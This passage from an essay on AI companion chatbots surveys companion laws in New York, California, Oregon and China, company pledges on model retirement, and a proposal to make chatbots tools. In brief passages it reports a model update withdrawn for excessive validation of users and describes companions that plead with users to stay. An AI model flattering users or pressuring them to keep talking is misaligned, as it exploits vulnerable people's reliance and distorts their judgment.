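New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025), they must also tell users, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

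California's first companion law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. Its successor for minors, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", comes closest to regulating persona changes. From July 2027, companies that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or "substantially modified" one (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). But the assessment covers harm to children, and a company could conclude that a new version is safe without considering how many users will miss the old one. Companies must also turn off a chatbot's long-term memory of conversations by default for children, which will make it harder for a companion to maintain a relationship with a child.

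Some of the laws resemble other duties in the psychologist's code. Oregon's law requires companies to draw on clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, which is similar to a duty of competence. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that Oregon's and Washington's laws also cover engagement optimisation, which relates to the duty not to exploit clients.

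A law can itself cause a disruption. New York's second companion law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots' conversations with minors. Penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Unless a court made an exception, these penalties could take a companion away from adults too and erase conversations they wanted to keep.

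China has gone furthest in regulating endings. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures, in force since 15 July 2026, that require companies to tell users before closing a companion service. Users must also be able to copy their chat history. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. A companion that responds to a goodbye with pleas to stay would probably break that rule.

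The measures have gaps, though. Article 20 sets no minimum notice period, and a company that can't warn users beforehand may announce the closure promptly instead (full text in Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Article 22 requires a safety assessment when new technology significantly changes a service, which could apply to a new underlying model, but the report goes to the provincial regulator, not to users. Fines reach at most 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and only where someone's life or health has suffered.

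The Chinese measures also led to closures. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that, besides Qwen and Doubao, a third large platform, Yuanbao, announced that it was suspending its AI agent features. Advance notice of a closure is worth requiring, since a warning reduced feelings of loss in the one experiment that tested it, but many users also need help beyond notice.

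### What companies have promised

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about old models. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that some users value particular models. Users can't talk to a model in storage, but the company could bring it back. Under Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

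OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Earlier that year it had withdrawn an update after users complained of excessive validation. According to Vecchione and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in its own review that it had not treated the problem as serious enough to block the launch.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it let software developers keep using the model for eleven months longer than ChatGPT users. A business needs time to test a replacement, and someone who has talked to the same persona every day for a year might need time too.

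Character.AI reminds users in its chats that characters aren't real people and that they should treat what characters write as fiction. This is honest about what a character is, but it doesn't cover what will happen to the character. After the protests of 2023, Replika let earlier users return to their old companions, but nothing obliges it to do so again.

### Tools instead of companions

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, want to discourage people from treating chatbots as companions in the first place. They argue that companies give chatbots personality and warmth, which exploit a human tendency to see minds in things, and that training rewards replies people perceive as empathic. The user confides in software that has nothing at stake and can't be held to account. As the model adapts to what the user likes, it draws the user further towards what it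 reinforces. They think conversational AI should primarily be a tool that supports human systems, not a substitute for human relationships.

If companies stopped inviting emotional reliance, the second premise of the argument for a duty of care would mostly no longer hold. Most people might not miss the warmth much. In the British experiment, warmer chatbots made people more eager to continue but had no detectable effect on their mental health after a month. But over 15 minutes, a caring chatbot relieved loneliness more than a formal one did, so some lonely people would probably lose some short-term comfort.

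Most of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees came to rely on general-purpose products for emotional support, so a new label won't be enough. Companies would have to change how chatbots behave, for example by making them flatter users less and let conversations end. Even then, some people would confide in the chatbots, and a company that knew this would still have a duty to warn those users before a major change.

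For people who already have a companion, turning it into a tool would be much like the cold update in the experiments, which users expected to mourn. A company that adopts the proposal would therefore need to make the change carefully. It could change the product for new users first and, unless the old persona is dangerous, give existing users several months to decide whether to stay, move elsewhere or say goodbye.
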